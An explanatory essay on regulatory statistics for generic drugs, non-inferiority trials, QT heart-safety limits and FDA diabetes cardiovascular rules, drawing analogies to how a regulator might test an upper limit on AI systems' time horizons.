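A drug has a narrow therapeutic index if a small difference in dose can cause serious treatment failure or side effects. Doctors have long worried about generic versions of such drugs. For example, the American Academy of Neurology opposed switching epilepsy patients to generics without their doctor's approval. In 2009 Davit and colleagues still defended generic substitution for all drugs, noting that none of the 49 studies with large differences involved a narrow-index drug.

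FDA's 2022 draft nevertheless set a stricter test for these drugs. Each volunteer takes both products more than once, and the copy has to pass three checks:

- It must meet a limit scaled to the original's variation, which becomes tighter when the original is very consistent.
- It must also meet the ordinary 80–125% limits, so scaling can never make the test easier.
- The firm must show that the copy's within-person standard deviation is less than 2.5 times the original's. Otherwise a copy could match the original on average and still be much more erratic.

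European regulators instead use a fixed interval of 90–111%, in which the upper limit is the reciprocal of the lower one, as in 80–125%. They decide drug by drug where it applies. *Investigation into the interchangeability of generic formulations using immunosuppressants* used the European rules for three drugs that prevent transplant rejection. The tighter interval applied to total exposure and peak concentration for ciclosporin, but only to total exposure for tacrolimus. The ordinary 80–125% limits applied to mycophenolate mofetil.

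A tighter interval requires a more precise study. With 24 volunteers and 10% variation, a copy with an observed ratio of 0.95 would just pass with a 90–111% interval. If the variation were 25%, the copy would fail even at an observed ratio of 1, and the firm would have to enrol more people.

### When the noise comes from the test

Scaling works for highly variable drugs because the limits depend on s, the variation within a person, rather than on the study's standard error. Enrolling fewer volunteers raises the standard error but barely changes s or the limits, so scaling gives firms no reason to run small studies.

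Scaling the limits to a drug's variability can still reward careless studies. A study's estimate of s, the within-subject standard deviation, includes laboratory error as well as real variation in the body. If the true variation is 20% and sloppy blood analysis adds another 25%, the combined figure is about 32%, which is above the switch-over to scaled limits, so the limits widen to about 75–133%. The laboratory error also widens the firm's confidence interval, which makes it harder to pass, but with enough volunteers the wider limits can more than make up for this.

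In the earlier time-horizon example, the developer's interval ran from 1.5 to 6 hours because the tasks measured the horizon imprecisely. There was no original system with a long record of safe use whose own variability could justify an interval that wide. Suppose a regulator nevertheless scaled the four-hour limit to the width of the developer's interval. If the interval extends by a factor of k either side of the estimate, as before, its upper bound is k times the estimate, and the regulator would accept an upper bound of up to 4 × k hours. The k's cancel, so any system with an estimate below four hours passes, however imprecise the test. The developer no longer has to prove that the horizon is below the limit, and the rule becomes the simple acceptance that OIML describes.

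A system with a true horizon of six hours would then pass a careful test (k = 1.25) about 0.1% of the time, a moderately careful one (k = 2) about 17% of the time, and a crude one (k = 4) about 32% of the time. With the limit fixed at four hours, the system would pass less than 2% of the time in all three cases.

FDA also lets makers of highly variable drugs enrol more volunteers or plan the study in stages, without changing the limit. A developer with an imprecise horizon estimate could similarly run more tasks, or add a second batch that it committed to before seeing the first results.

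## Non-inferiority trials: the margin and the ability to detect a difference

The maker of a new drug has to show that it works, and the clearest way is to compare it with a placebo. But if a good treatment for a deadly disease already exists, giving half the patients a placebo is usually unethical. *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (ICH E10), a guideline agreed on by drug regulators and companies, advises against it. The maker can instead compare the new drug with the existing treatment, called the active control. A new drug that beats the control clearly works. If the maker expects the two drugs to be about equally good, it can run a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that the new drug is at most slightly worse. Such a drug can still be worth having if it is safer or easier to take.

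Let C be the benefit that patients get from the control, T the benefit they get from the new drug, and M the margin. The null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse by at least the margin:

C − T ≥ M.

The firm rejects the null hypothesis if the upper bound of the confidence interval for C − T is below M. It does not have to run the other half of the generic-drug test, because it is acceptable for the new drug to work better than the control. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) recommends a 95% interval, which has a 2.5% error rate at each end. The consumer's risk is therefore half the 5% that FDA accepts for generics.

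A new drug can be declared non-inferior even when the data show that it is worse than the control. Trials of drugs that prevent deaths or strokes often report a relative risk, which is the rate of these events on the new drug divided by the rate on the control. A relative risk above 1 means that the new drug did worse. If the margin is 1.12 and the interval runs from 1.01 to 1.11, the new drug passes even though the whole interval is above 1.

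### Deriving the margin

A non-inferiority trial has no placebo group, so a regulator has to use older trials to estimate how much better the control is than a placebo. The FDA then uses two margins. M1 is the whole effect that it assumes the control has in the new trial, and M2 is the largest part of that effect that doctors would accept losing. A new drug that falls short of the control by less than M1 is better than a placebo, and one that falls short by less than M2 also keeps enough of the control's benefit.

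Suppose earlier trials compared the control with a placebo and found a relative risk of 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.80. The best estimate is that the control prevents 40% of events, but the data are also compatible with it preventing only 20%. FDA would typically assume 20%, the cautious end of the interval.

1. If the risk on the control is 0.80 times the risk on a placebo, the risk on a placebo is 1/0.80, or 1.25, times the risk on the control. A useless new drug would do as badly as the placebo, so M1 is 1.25.
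2. Suppose doctors decide that the new drug must keep at least half of the control's effect. On the log scale, M1 is 0.223 and half of it is 0.112, which converts back to a ratio of about 1.12. This is M2.
3. The new drug passes if the upper bound of its relative risk against the control is below 1.12. Its risk would then be less than 1.12 × 0.80, or about 0.89, times the risk on a placebo, so it would prevent at least a tenth of events.

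The table shows three possible trials. In each, patients do equally well on both drugs and an ordinary test would find no significant difference.

| Relative risk, new drug against control | Rules out M1 (1.25)? | Rules out M2 (1.12)? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (0.92–1.09) | yes | yes | works, and keeps at least half of the control's effect |
| 1.00 (0.85–1.18) | yes | no | works, but may have lost too much of the effect |
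| 1.00 (0.75–1.33) | no | no | may be no better than a placebo |

The stricter margin needs a much larger trial. If the two drugs are truly equal, a trial has to record about 630 events to have an 80% chance of ruling out 1.25, and about 2,520 to have the same chance of ruling out 1.12. If 5% of patients have an event, the two trials need roughly 13,000 and 50,000 patients.

FDA applied this method to a trial comparing the blood thinner ximelagatran with warfarin in people with an irregular heartbeat. Six earlier trials of warfarin against a placebo gave a combined relative risk of 0.361 for strokes and other clots, with an upper bound of 0.527. M1 was therefore 1/0.527, or about 1.90, and keeping half of the effect made M2 about 1.38. In the new trial, the relative risk for ximelagatran compared with warfarin was 1.39, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The difference was not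 statistically significant, but the upper bound was above both margins, so the trial had not shown that ximelagatran was better than a placebo.

Sometimes the older trials are too inconsistent to give a margin. FDA describes six trials of aspirin for preventing death after a heart attack. Five favoured aspirin, but in the largest, patients on aspirin died slightly more often than those on a placebo. The combined relative risk was 0.86, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.08, so aspirin may have had no effect on deaths. A non-inferiority trial against aspirin therefore could not show that a new drug prevents deaths. Leaving out the largest trial would have produced a margin, but FDA considers this invalid unless there is a good clinical or scientific reason.

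### Who decides how much effect a drug may lose

M1 comes from data, while M2 depends on clinical judgement. Trials of heart drugs usually require the new drug to keep half of the control's effect. The FDA acknowledges that this is partly because requiring more would make the trials impractically large. It treats M1 as a strict requirement but is more flexible about M2, and might accept a drug shown to keep 48% of the effect instead of 50%.

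EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, objected to M2 in its comments on FDA's 2010 draft. It called the choice of M2 subjective and argued that ruling out M1 should be enough, since a drug tested against a placebo only has to show an effect above zero. The final version gave no new definition, according to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*. FDA's main defence is that researchers run these trials because it would be wrong to deny patients the control's benefit, so it would usually be wrong to approve a drug that loses most of it. That is a good reason to have some M2 for deadly diseases, but it does not explain why the figure should be half.

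The European Medicines Agency (EMA) released a draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) and took comments until 31 May 2026. The draft would replace EMA guidelines from 2000 and 2005 but keeps the basic method. In its example, the control beats a placebo by 13 points, with an interval from 10 to 16. A margin of 4 preserves at least 60% of 10, the cautious estimate of the control's effect.

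The draft is stricter than FDA's guidance about how a firm may justify the margin. EMA notes that losing a fixed fraction of a very large control effect could still seriously harm patients, so the firm has to explain what the loss would mean for them. If no feasible trial could rule out an important loss, EMA wants the firm to say so rather than choose a margin it can meet. FDA allows a wider M2 for a drug with fewer serious side effects or another important advantage. EMA would not let a firm widen the margin for advantages the firm only assumes, but EMA could count advantages the trial demonstrates when weighing the drug's benefits and risks.

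FDA and ICH have not made similar changes. FDA's web page for its 2016 guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, still listed that version as final in March 2026. EMA's page for E10, *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*, lists a current version and no revision.

A four-hour limit on time horizons would depend on judgement, as M2 does, but a regulator would have no equivalent of the placebo trials behind M1, because nobody has measured the horizon at which AI systems start to cause serious harm.

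### Could the trial have found a difference?

If patients do equally well on the new drug and the control, either both drugs worked or neither did. FDA has recognised this problem in its regulations since 1985. A trial has assay sensitivity if it could have detected a difference of a given size between treatments. In a non-inferiority trial, this means the control would have beaten a placebo by at least M1 if the trial had included one.

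Many trials lack the ability to detect a difference between treatments, even when researchers run them well. Effective drugs for depression, anxiety, insomnia and pain often fail to beat a placebo. The FDA therefore warns that a non-inferiority trial of a new drug for one of these conditions may be uninformative.

The 2.5% error rate does not protect patients if the control fails to work in the trial. In the invented example, a trial with 2,520 events has an 80% chance of passing a drug that is exactly as good as the control. If the control has no effect in that trial, a sugar pill is just as good, so it also has an 80% chance of passing. If it passes, the test result is correct, since the two pills do not differ, but the regulator wrongly concludes that the sugar pill works.

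To use M1, a regulator has to assume that the control is about as effective in the new trial as it was in the old ones. This constancy assumption can fail as medicine changes. For example, ACE inhibitors reduced deaths from heart failure when doctors added them to the treatments of the time. Patients now often take other effective drugs as well, and FDA says it does not know whether the old effect would still hold.

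A partial loss of effect is also a problem. Suppose the control in the invented example now prevents only 5% of events instead of the 20% the regulator assumed. The relative risk of a sugar pill against the control is then 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which is below M2. In the trial with 2,520 events, the sugar pill would pass about a third of the time.

Whether a control's effect stays constant can depend on whether researchers express it as a difference or a ratio. Suppose a control always reduces treatment failures by a quarter. If 80% of untreated patients fail, the control lowers this to 60%, a difference of 20 percentage points. If better general care later cuts failures among untreated patients to 20%, the control lowers this to 15%, a difference of only 5 points. A margin of 20 points from the older trials would then let a useless drug pass, but a margin on the ratio would still work. The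 FDA faced this problem with drugs that dissolve clots after a heart attack. It approved reteplase with a margin of 1.05 percentage points in the death rate, but used relative risks for later drugs because deaths among untreated patients were falling.

The usual method has a small safeguard against these problems, because it takes the cautious end of the interval from the old trials as well as from the new one. The synthesis method instead combines the old and new results into a single estimate of the new drug's effect against a placebo. In EMA's example, the new drug beats the control by 5 points and the control beats a placebo by 13, so the new drug beats a placebo by an estimated 18. The synthesis method gives an interval from 11.3 to 24.7, and the usual method gives a wider one, from 9.0 to 27.0. The extra width may cover a slight weakening of the control's effect, but you can't tell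 from either interval how likely a larger change is. FDA describes this uncertainty as scientific and largely impossible to quantify.

### Why a careless trial can pass

Careless work in a placebo-controlled trial usually hurts the firm because it hides the drug's effect, but in a non-inferiority trial it can help the firm by hiding that the new drug is less effective.

Suppose 10% of patients have a stroke on a placebo, 8% on the control, and 10% on a new drug that does nothing. In a well-run trial, the relative risk is 1.25 and the new drug should fail. If half of the control group stop taking their pills, 9% of that group have a stroke and the relative risk falls to 1.11. If doctors also mistake other problems for strokes, adding 10 false cases per 100 patients to each group, the rates become 20% and 19%. The relative risk is then 1.05, which puts the useless drug well inside the margin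 of 1.12. The false cases also narrow the confidence interval, because its width depends mainly on the number of events.

These errors move the estimate itself towards "no difference", whereas noise in a generic-drug study generally makes it harder for the firm to pass. Other errors of this kind include giving patients the wrong treatment, enrolling people who do not have the disease, and losing contact with patients before the trial ends. FDA says researchers usually cannot correct for poor quality afterwards.

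Researchers normally analyse every patient in the group to which they were randomly assigned, even those who never took the drug. This approach is cautious when a firm has to show a difference, but it can favour a firm that has to show there is little difference. EMA still wants firms to include nearly all randomised patients, since excluding those who did not follow the protocol can introduce other biases. It asks firms to choose methods that would remain cautious if the new drug were worse than the control.

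A firm can provide some evidence that its trial was able to detect a difference. Under EMA's draft, firms should plan this check in advance and compare the control group with patients in earlier trials, including their outcomes, protocol violations and missing data. A placebo group would test this directly, but it is often unethical. Studies of whether drugs disturb the heart's rhythm can test it with a positive control, a drug with a known effect.

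A time-horizon test has a related weakness, because a system that scores low for any reason looks safer. Besides reporting an upper bound below four hours, the developer would need to show that the test could have detected a longer horizon if the system had one.

### How small losses add up

Even if every trial is accurate, effectiveness can decline when each new drug becomes the control for the next. Statisticians call this biocreep. If three successive drugs each keep 90% of the previous drug's effect, the third has 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the original drug's effect. Each approval could be reasonable by itself, since a 10% loss may not matter to patients.

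In the invented example, biocreep could erase the control's assumed effect in two steps. The control's risk is at most 0.80 times the risk on a placebo. A drug that only just meets the margin of 1.12 could therefore have up to 0.89 times the placebo risk. If that drug becomes the next control, another drug that only just meets the same margin could have the same risk as a placebo. Two steps are enough because M2 is half of M1 on the log scale.

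To prevent this, regulators can require firms to use a control whose own effect is well established. FDA says the most obvious choice is a drug that earlier trials compared with a placebo. If several similar drugs differ in strength, FDA suggests using the one with the largest estimated effect. EMA says a firm that wants to show its drug is close to existing treatment should usually compare it with the best available option.

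Margins that depend on the control's success rate can make biocreep worse. From the 1990s, most trials comparing antibiotics for FDA approval used margins that widened as cure rates fell. If the better drug cured 70–79% of patients, the other could be up to 20 percentage points worse. A series of slightly weaker antibiotics could therefore have loosened the test for the next one. According to FDA's 2016 guidance, antibiotic trials commonly use margins of 10 to 15 points.

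A fixed four-hour limit would not drift in this way. But if a regulator allowed each new AI system to have a horizon up to 10% longer than the last approved one, the permitted horizon could be 33% longer after three more approvals.

### An AI system tested for non-inferiority

The MASAI trial in Sweden was a non-inferiority trial of AI in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. It tested whether AI could reduce this work without causing screening to miss many more cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the primary results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

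The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening does not find and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

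The margin was 20%, so the upper bound on the ratio of the AI group's interval-cancer rate to the control group's had to be below 1.20. According to the cancer news site ecancer, doctors diagnosed 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening passed.

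The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. The data are compatible with a rate anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than with standard screening. According to The ASCO Post, the trial could not rule out an increase of up to 0.28 interval cancers per 1,000 women.

The AI also passed only narrowly. By the standard approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper bound to about 1.21, and the AI would have failed. Because there were so few interval cancers in total, the AI group's rate had to be about 11% lower than the control group's for the upper bound to fall below 1.20. If the two methods had been exactly equal, a trial with this many interval cancers would have passed only about 23% of the time.

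Other results suggest that the trial could detect differences between the groups. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Most of the difference came from the additional cancers that screening found, 338 compared with 262. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its figure would still have been about 78%. Some of the additional cancers might never have made the women ill, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is real because most of them were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

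The case for accepting a 20% margin is that AI reduces radiologists' reading workload, which fell by 44% according to the panel. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

The trial tested version 1.7 of the software, and the developer has since released version 2.1. *Performance across different versions* compares the two on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the outcome on which MASAI was judged, the figures were almost the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The trial took more than four years from the first enrolment to publication, so a regulator would have to decide whether this comparison is enough evidence to apply the trial's result to version 2.1.

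## Heart-safety limits for new drugs

A non-inferiority trial limits how much benefit patients might lose. Regulators apply the same one-sided logic to harm in an upper-limit test, in which a firm must show that a side effect is smaller than a fixed number. Two heart-safety rules work this way. One limits how much a new drug may disturb the heart's electrical rhythm. The other, which the FDA applied to diabetes drugs from 2008 to 2020, limited how much a drug might raise the risk of heart attacks, strokes and death from heart or blood-vessel disease.

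### The 10-millisecond limit

An electrical signal starts each heartbeat, and the heart muscle has to recover before the next one. The QT interval on an electrocardiogram (ECG) measures how long the signal and recovery take together, usually about 400 milliseconds. Some drugs lengthen it, which can set off torsade de pointes, a fast, abnormal rhythm that can cause sudden death. Several drugs have left the market for this reason. The rhythm occurs too rarely to measure in most trials, so regulators use the QT interval instead, although it predicts the danger imperfectly.

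*The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (ICH E14, 2005) sets out the test. Most new drugs go through a "thorough QT study", usually in healthy volunteers. Researchers compare the new drug with a placebo and correct each QT interval for heart rate, because the interval shortens as the heart speeds up. Where it is safe, they also give doses well above the normal maximum, since other medicines or foods can raise the amount of a drug in a patient's blood.

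The researchers record ECGs at many times after the dose. At each time, they subtract the average interval on the placebo from the average on the drug. The study is "negative" if the upper bound of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the largest of these differences is below 10 milliseconds (ms). If Δ is the largest true difference, the null hypothesis is

Δ ≥ 10 ms,

and the firm has to reject it. The consumer's risk is 5%, as it is for generics, because a one-sided 95% bound is the top of an ordinary 90% interval.

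The drug has to stay under the limit at every time point, so this is another intersection-union test, and a harmless drug has many chances to fail. Suppose a drug has no effect and researchers test it at 10 time points with independent errors. It fails about 9% of the time if the standard error of each difference is 2.5 ms, and about 70% of the time if the standard error is 3.5 ms. A firm therefore has good reason to measure precisely, for instance by taking several ECGs at each time point.

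ICH based the limit on experience with earlier drugs, in which those that lengthened the average interval by about 5 ms or less did not appear to cause torsade de pointes. It chose the 10 ms bound to give reasonable assurance that the true effect is no more than about 5 ms. But the test holds the chance of passing to 5% or less only for drugs whose true effect is at least 10 ms. With a standard error of 2.5 ms at a single time point, a drug with a true effect of 8 ms passes about 20% of the time. With a standard error of 1 ms, it passes about 64% of the time, because a more precise study is more likely to show that the effect is below 10 ms. When a regulator tests against a bound larger than the effect it cares about, drugs with effects between the two become more likely to pass as studies become more precise.

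A drug that misses the limit can still reach patients. ICH treats a "positive" study as a reason to collect more ECGs in later trials. Its *E14 Q&As (R3)* (2015) recommends intensive monitoring in the large final trials if the average increase at the normal dose is below 20 ms. If the increase is above 20 ms, it also recommends intensive monitoring of every patient in the mid-stage trials.

### A control that has to show its effect

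A study may find no lengthening of the QT interval because the drug causes none or because the study could not have detected it. ICH therefore asks for a positive control, usually the antibiotic moxifloxacin, which is known to lengthen the interval modestly. If the researchers cannot detect the control's effect, their negative result for the new drug does not count. Detecting it demonstrates assay sensitivity, which many non-inferiority trials cannot do. A positive control is also ethically easier to include than a placebo group in a trial for a deadly disease, because healthy volunteers need only a single dose.

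ICH sets two conditions. The lower bound of the control's one-sided 95% interval must be above zero, which shows that the study can detect some lengthening. The study must also be able to detect an effect of about 5 ms. A firm can show this with a control whose lower bound is above 5 ms, or with one whose usual effect is close to 5 ms. In both cases, the control's measured effect should be reasonably similar to its usual effect in size and timing.

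An invented example shows why the first condition is not enough. The control usually adds 12 ms, the standard error is 1.5 ms, and in the last row the measuring equipment registers only a third of any real change.

| New drug: estimate (upper bound) | Control: estimate (lower bound) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms (4.5) | 12 ms (9.5) | the negative result counts |
| 2 ms (4.5) | 1 ms (−1.5) | the study detected nothing, so it proves nothing |
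| 6 ms (8.5) | 4 ms (1.5) | the drug is under the limit, but its true effect is 18 ms |

In the last row, the control's lower bound is above zero, so the study meets the first condition. The fault is visible only when the control's result is compared with its usual 12 ms. More volunteers would not help, because they would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

The control's effect must also be the right size. ICH warns that a study that detects a very large effect might still miss one of 5 ms. If the control's effect is too large, researchers can check whether the study still detects the smaller effect that remains after it has partly worn off.

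Positive controls have made it easier to adopt new equipment. Portable devices that record ECGs continuously largely replaced cart-based machines in thorough QT studies without formal validation, because they performed well in studies with a positive control. A positive control can also work without full blinding, if the people reading the ECGs do not know which treatment each participant received and the researchers handle every group the same way.

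ICH is reluctant to conclude that a drug has no effect if the study had no control. It considers an upper bound below 10 ms enough only to make a true effect of 20 ms unlikely, so the same data support a weaker conclusion than they would with a control.

A control tests the measurements, but not whether volunteers absorbed enough of the new drug. If a firm gave too low a dose, the control would still work and the drug would look safe. Thorough QT studies guard against this by using high doses and taking blood samples.

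### Using the drug's concentration

Analysing each time point separately uses the data inefficiently, because the effect of most drugs depends on how much is in the blood. In 2005 researchers were still investigating whether they could model that relationship directly. Since 2015, ICH has accepted a concentration-response model as the main basis for judging a drug.

In the simplest version, researchers pool the measurements from all doses and fit a straight line relating concentration to the change in the QT interval. The limit is still 10 ms, but it now applies to the top of the 90% interval at the highest concentration that patients are likely to reach. Suppose the line rises by 1 ms for every 100 nanograms per millilitre, and that highest concentration is 400. The predicted effect is 4 ms. If the standard error of the slope is a quarter of its value, the top of the interval is about 5.6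 ms and the drug passes.

A firm may be able to use data from early studies that raise the dose step by step instead of running a separate QT study. If those studies reach concentrations far enough above what patients will experience, ICH does not require a positive control, because an effect that is hard to see at normal concentrations should be easier to see at several times that level. High concentrations check the equipment less directly than a positive control does, and ICH asks for ECG recording as careful as in a dedicated study.

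The model adds a source of error that the confidence interval does not include. ICH acknowledges that models with different assumptions can give conflicting results on the same data, so it wants firms to specify the model, and the criteria for selecting it, before they analyse the data. Predictions are also less reliable above the range of concentrations that volunteers reached.

ICH has continued to revise its advice, most recently in *Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2022), the joint questions and answers it published with its guideline on laboratory and animal tests.

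### Why FDA set a limit for diabetes drugs

Before 2008, FDA approved drugs for type 2 diabetes mainly because they lowered blood sugar. The trials usually lasted about six months and often excluded people with heart disease, the leading cause of death among people with type 2 diabetes. In 2007 Nissen and Wolski pooled more than 40 fairly small trials of rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, and found a 43% higher risk of heart attack. *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight* (Regier, Venkat and Close, 2016) recounts that their paper led to a congressional investigation and that many people accused FDA of failing to protect the public.

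Muraglitazar, like rosiglitazone, raised concern, and FDA (2018) listed it among other cases in a review for its advisers. Of 2,374 patients on the drug, 35 died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 in the comparison groups. The risk ratio was 2.23, with a confidence interval from 1.07 to 4.66. With so few events, the data were compatible with anything from almost no extra risk to more than four times the risk.

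FDA's advisers voted 14–2 in July 2008 to recommend a long-term heart-safety trial, or equivalent evidence, for every new diabetes drug. Most of them thought an upper bound between 1.2 and 1.4 on the risk ratio was reasonable. The rule came partly from concerns about rosiglitazone's heart safety that the agency later dropped.

### 1.8 before approval, 1.3 after it

FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) told firms to compare the rate of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke on the new drug with the rate in a control group. The agency judged the result by the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio. The consumer's risk is therefore 2.5%, as in a non-inferiority trial.

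| Upper bound before approval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | the firm needs more data before it applies |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | FDA can approve the drug, but generally requires a later trial to show an upper bound below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | generally no further trial |

In the last two cases, the drug's benefits still had to outweigh its risks overall. The guidance was not legally binding, but the later trials were required under a 2007 law. In practice, according to Regier and colleagues, every new type of diabetes drug that the FDA approved after 2008 went through a dedicated outcomes trial.

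The number of events a firm needs depends on how narrow the confidence interval must be. If the two groups are the same size and patients have D events in total, the standard error of the log of the risk ratio is roughly 2/√D. As in a non-inferiority trial, the number of patients matters mainly through the number of events they have.

1. The firm passes if the estimated log ratio plus 1.96 standard errors is below ln L.
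2. If the true ratio is 1, the estimated log ratio scatters around zero. It falls below 1.28 standard errors 90% of the time.
3. For a 90% chance of passing, ln L must therefore equal 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors, or 3.24 × 2/√D.
4. Solving for D gives D = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln L)².

For a limit of 1.8, ln L is 0.588 and the firm needs about 122 events. For a limit of 1.3, ln L is 0.262 and it needs about 611. The statistics-software company SAS (2015) gives the same two figures. The second limit requires five times as many events because the formula divides by the square of ln L, which is less than half as large for 1.3. If 2% of patients have an event each year and the firm follows them for two years, it needs about 3,000 patients for the first limit and 15,000 for the second.

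Using the same formula, the table shows how often drugs with different true risks would pass.

| True risk ratio | Passes 1.8 with 122 events | Passes 1.3 with 611 events |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.2 | 61% | 17% |
| 1.3 | 44% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 1.8 | 2.5% | under 0.1% |

A drug that raised heart risk by 30% would reach the market 44% of the time. The FDA accepted this for a few years so that patients could get good drugs sooner. The later trial would then detect nearly all the drugs that raised risk this much.

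For the first limit, FDA added that an estimated ratio of 1.5 "would not be reassuring", even with an upper bound below 1.8. By the formula, a firm would need more than 460 events to get that result, and the lower bound would be about 1.25. The study would then show a real increase in risk and still meet the limit, much as a non-inferiority trial can pass a drug that the data show to be worse. FDA addressed this problem by considering the estimate as well as the bound, but it did not define "reassuring".

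### Undecided data now counted against the firm

FDA was reviewing three drugs when it issued the rule. According to FDA, their trials had recorded 40 cardiovascular events for saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin. Even 40 events, split evenly between equal groups, would give an upper bound of about 1.86, above the 1.8 limit. With 18 events, the estimated ratio would have to be about 0.71 or lower to meet the limit, so the firm would need to observe a substantial benefit to rule out a large harm. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Diabetes drug delays stir controversy* reported that FDA had told alogliptin's maker, Takeda, that it might not approve the drug because of insufficient heart-safety data. Takeda had applied before FDA finished the guidance.

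The later trials of these three drugs recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621 events. In the saxagliptin trial, 16,492 patients took the drug or a placebo along with usual care. Those on saxagliptin did not have more heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths, so the drug met the limit. However, more of them went to hospital with heart failure, which was not part of the main measure. A trial of a similar drug, sitagliptin, found no increase in heart failure, and Regier and colleagues considered the question unresolved. The upper-limit test protected patients only against the harms in its definition, although the trial was large enough to reveal another.

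Liraglutide went through both stages. FDA approved it in 2010 and required a trial afterwards. As *Evaluation of Consistency of Treatment Response Across Regions* describes, its maker, Novo Nordisk, enrolled 9,340 people in 32 countries and reported results in 2016. The drug met the 1.3 limit and cut the risk of the main outcomes by 13%. Semaglutide's maker ran a smaller trial before approval, with 3,297 patients and a target of at least 122 events, enough to test the 1.8 limit. That trial also found a statistically significant reduction in risk.

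### The cost, and FDA's change of mind

By 2018 firms had completed eight outcomes trials under the rule, and none had found excess cardiovascular risk. The trials were expensive. When the rule came out, the trade publication Pink Sheet (2008) carried an estimate that a firm might need 4,000 to 6,000 patients at a typical cost of about $30,000 each, or $120–180 million. Hirshberg and Katz, in *Cardiovascular Outcome Studies With Novel Antidiabetes Agents*, later put the cost of these trials at hundreds of millions of dollars. Both worked for AstraZeneca, which sold saxagliptin. By 2017 firms had enrolled more than 160,000 patients, according to *New Antihyperglycemic Drugs and Heart Failure*.

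Regier and colleagues interviewed ten diabetes specialists, who disagreed about whether the rule was worthwhile. Steven Nissen, whose rosiglitazone paper had started the controversy, strongly defended it. Robert Ratner of the American Diabetes Association thought the trials had taught doctors little about heart disease and had used money and people that could have gone to studying other questions. Robert Eckel argued that serious safety problems would probably show up in the ordinary trials anyway.

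Eckel's argument is hard to reconcile with the numbers from before the rule. In a programme with 40 events, a drug that raised the risk by 50% would show a statistically significant increase only about a quarter of the time. But the record of eight safe drugs does suggest that large hidden harms are not common among new diabetes drugs, though it can't show that they are rare. If the eight were a random sample, the data would still be compatible, at a 5% error rate, with up to 31% of new drugs being harmful.

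In October 2018, the FDA asked its advisers whether it should still require proof of heart safety for every new drug, even when earlier trials gave no sign of a problem. AJMC's *After FDA Panel Vote Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials* reported that they voted 10–9 to keep the trials, though people on both sides wanted changes to the rule.

In March 2020 FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance. Its replacement, FDA's draft *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), sets no limit on the risk ratio. Instead, FDA asks for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug in the final-stage trials, with at least 1,500 patients taking it for a year and 500 for two years. Firms must also include patients whom the old trials tended to leave out, among them at least 600 with heart disease, 600 over 65 and 500 with moderate or severe kidney disease. FDA can still tell a firm to rule out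 a particular risk if it sees a reason for concern.

FDA thus switched from requiring a result to requiring an amount of data. If 1% of patients have an event each year and the control group has as much follow-up, the new minimum of 4,000 patient-years would yield about 80 events in total. With an estimated ratio of 1, the upper bound would be about 1.55, which meets the old 1.8 limit but not the 1.3 limit. However, the firm no longer has to prove that the ratio is below either limit, and FDA has to decide what an ambiguous result means.

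### Applying these rules to time horizons

Enforcing a four-hour limit on a system's time horizon would require an upper-limit test like the one in the QT rule. The QT rule also suggests how a regulator could check the test itself. A developer could run an older system with a well-established horizon on the same tasks, with the same tools and token budget. If the older system scored far below its usual horizon, the new system's result would not count.

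The older system's horizon would have to be close to the limit. A test that correctly measures a four-minute horizon may still be unable to detect a four-hour one, because the task suite might not have enough long tasks. The control would catch only faults that affect both systems, so a developer could still set up the older system well and the new one badly, much as a drug firm could give too low a dose of its own product. To guard against that, a regulator could require tests with more computing power and better tools than ordinary users would have, similar to the high dose in the QT study.

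A two-stage limit would reduce the number of acceptable systems that fail because the measurement is imprecise. A regulator could allow a limited release if the upper bound on a system's horizon was below eight hours, and a full release only once it was below four. With the middling test from earlier (k = 2), a system with a true horizon of 3 hours would pass the first stage about 75% of the time, compared with 17% under a four-hour limit. A system with a true horizon of 6 hours would pass the first stage 17% of the time and would almost never pass the second if that stage used the careful test. The careful test would need roughly ten times as many tasks as the middling one, if precision improves with the square root of the number of tasks.

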